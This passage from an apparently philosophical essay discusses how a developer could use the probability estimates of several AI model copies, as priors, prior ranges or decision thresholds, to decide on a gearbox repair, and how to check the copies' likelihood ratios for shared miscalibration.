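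A defender of precision can reply that "reasonable priors" is a vague standard, and that a range can be too wide to be useful. If the developer included every prior between 0 and 1, the range would still cover nearly every probability after any amount of evidence, because for any likelihood ratio there is a prior low enough to cancel it. Schervish and Seidenfeld's theorem avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of priors, but someone has to choose them. Choosing a range from 10% to 80% therefore takes judgment, just as choosing a single number does.

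This reply shows that no range is neutral, but not that the developer should base her choice of range on one model's weights. She can look for priors elsewhere, such as in repair statistics for that make of car, the opinions of mechanics, or the answers of models from other companies, although those models may have learned from much of the same text. The range of the copies alone is best treated as a minimum, because it leaves out any uncertainty that none of them represents.

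Ruth can also avoid choosing a set of priors by reporting the threshold at which a prior would change her decision. She will repair the gearbox if her odds of a fault, after seeing the evidence, are above 1. If the pooled evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, she should repair it if her prior odds were above 1/2, which is a probability of about 33%. With a ratio of 99, any prior above 1% is enough. She can then compare the threshold with what she knows about such cars, without having to accept the copies' prior.

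She would still rely on the copies for the likelihood ratio, and they might all misread the evidence in the same way. Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested reacted too strongly to experimental results. If the copies assign a ratio of 4 to evidence that deserves only 2, they will put the threshold at 20% when it should be 33%. Comparing the copies can't reveal this error. The developer would have to give them reports on cars whose gearboxes mechanics have already opened, and check how often the faults were there.
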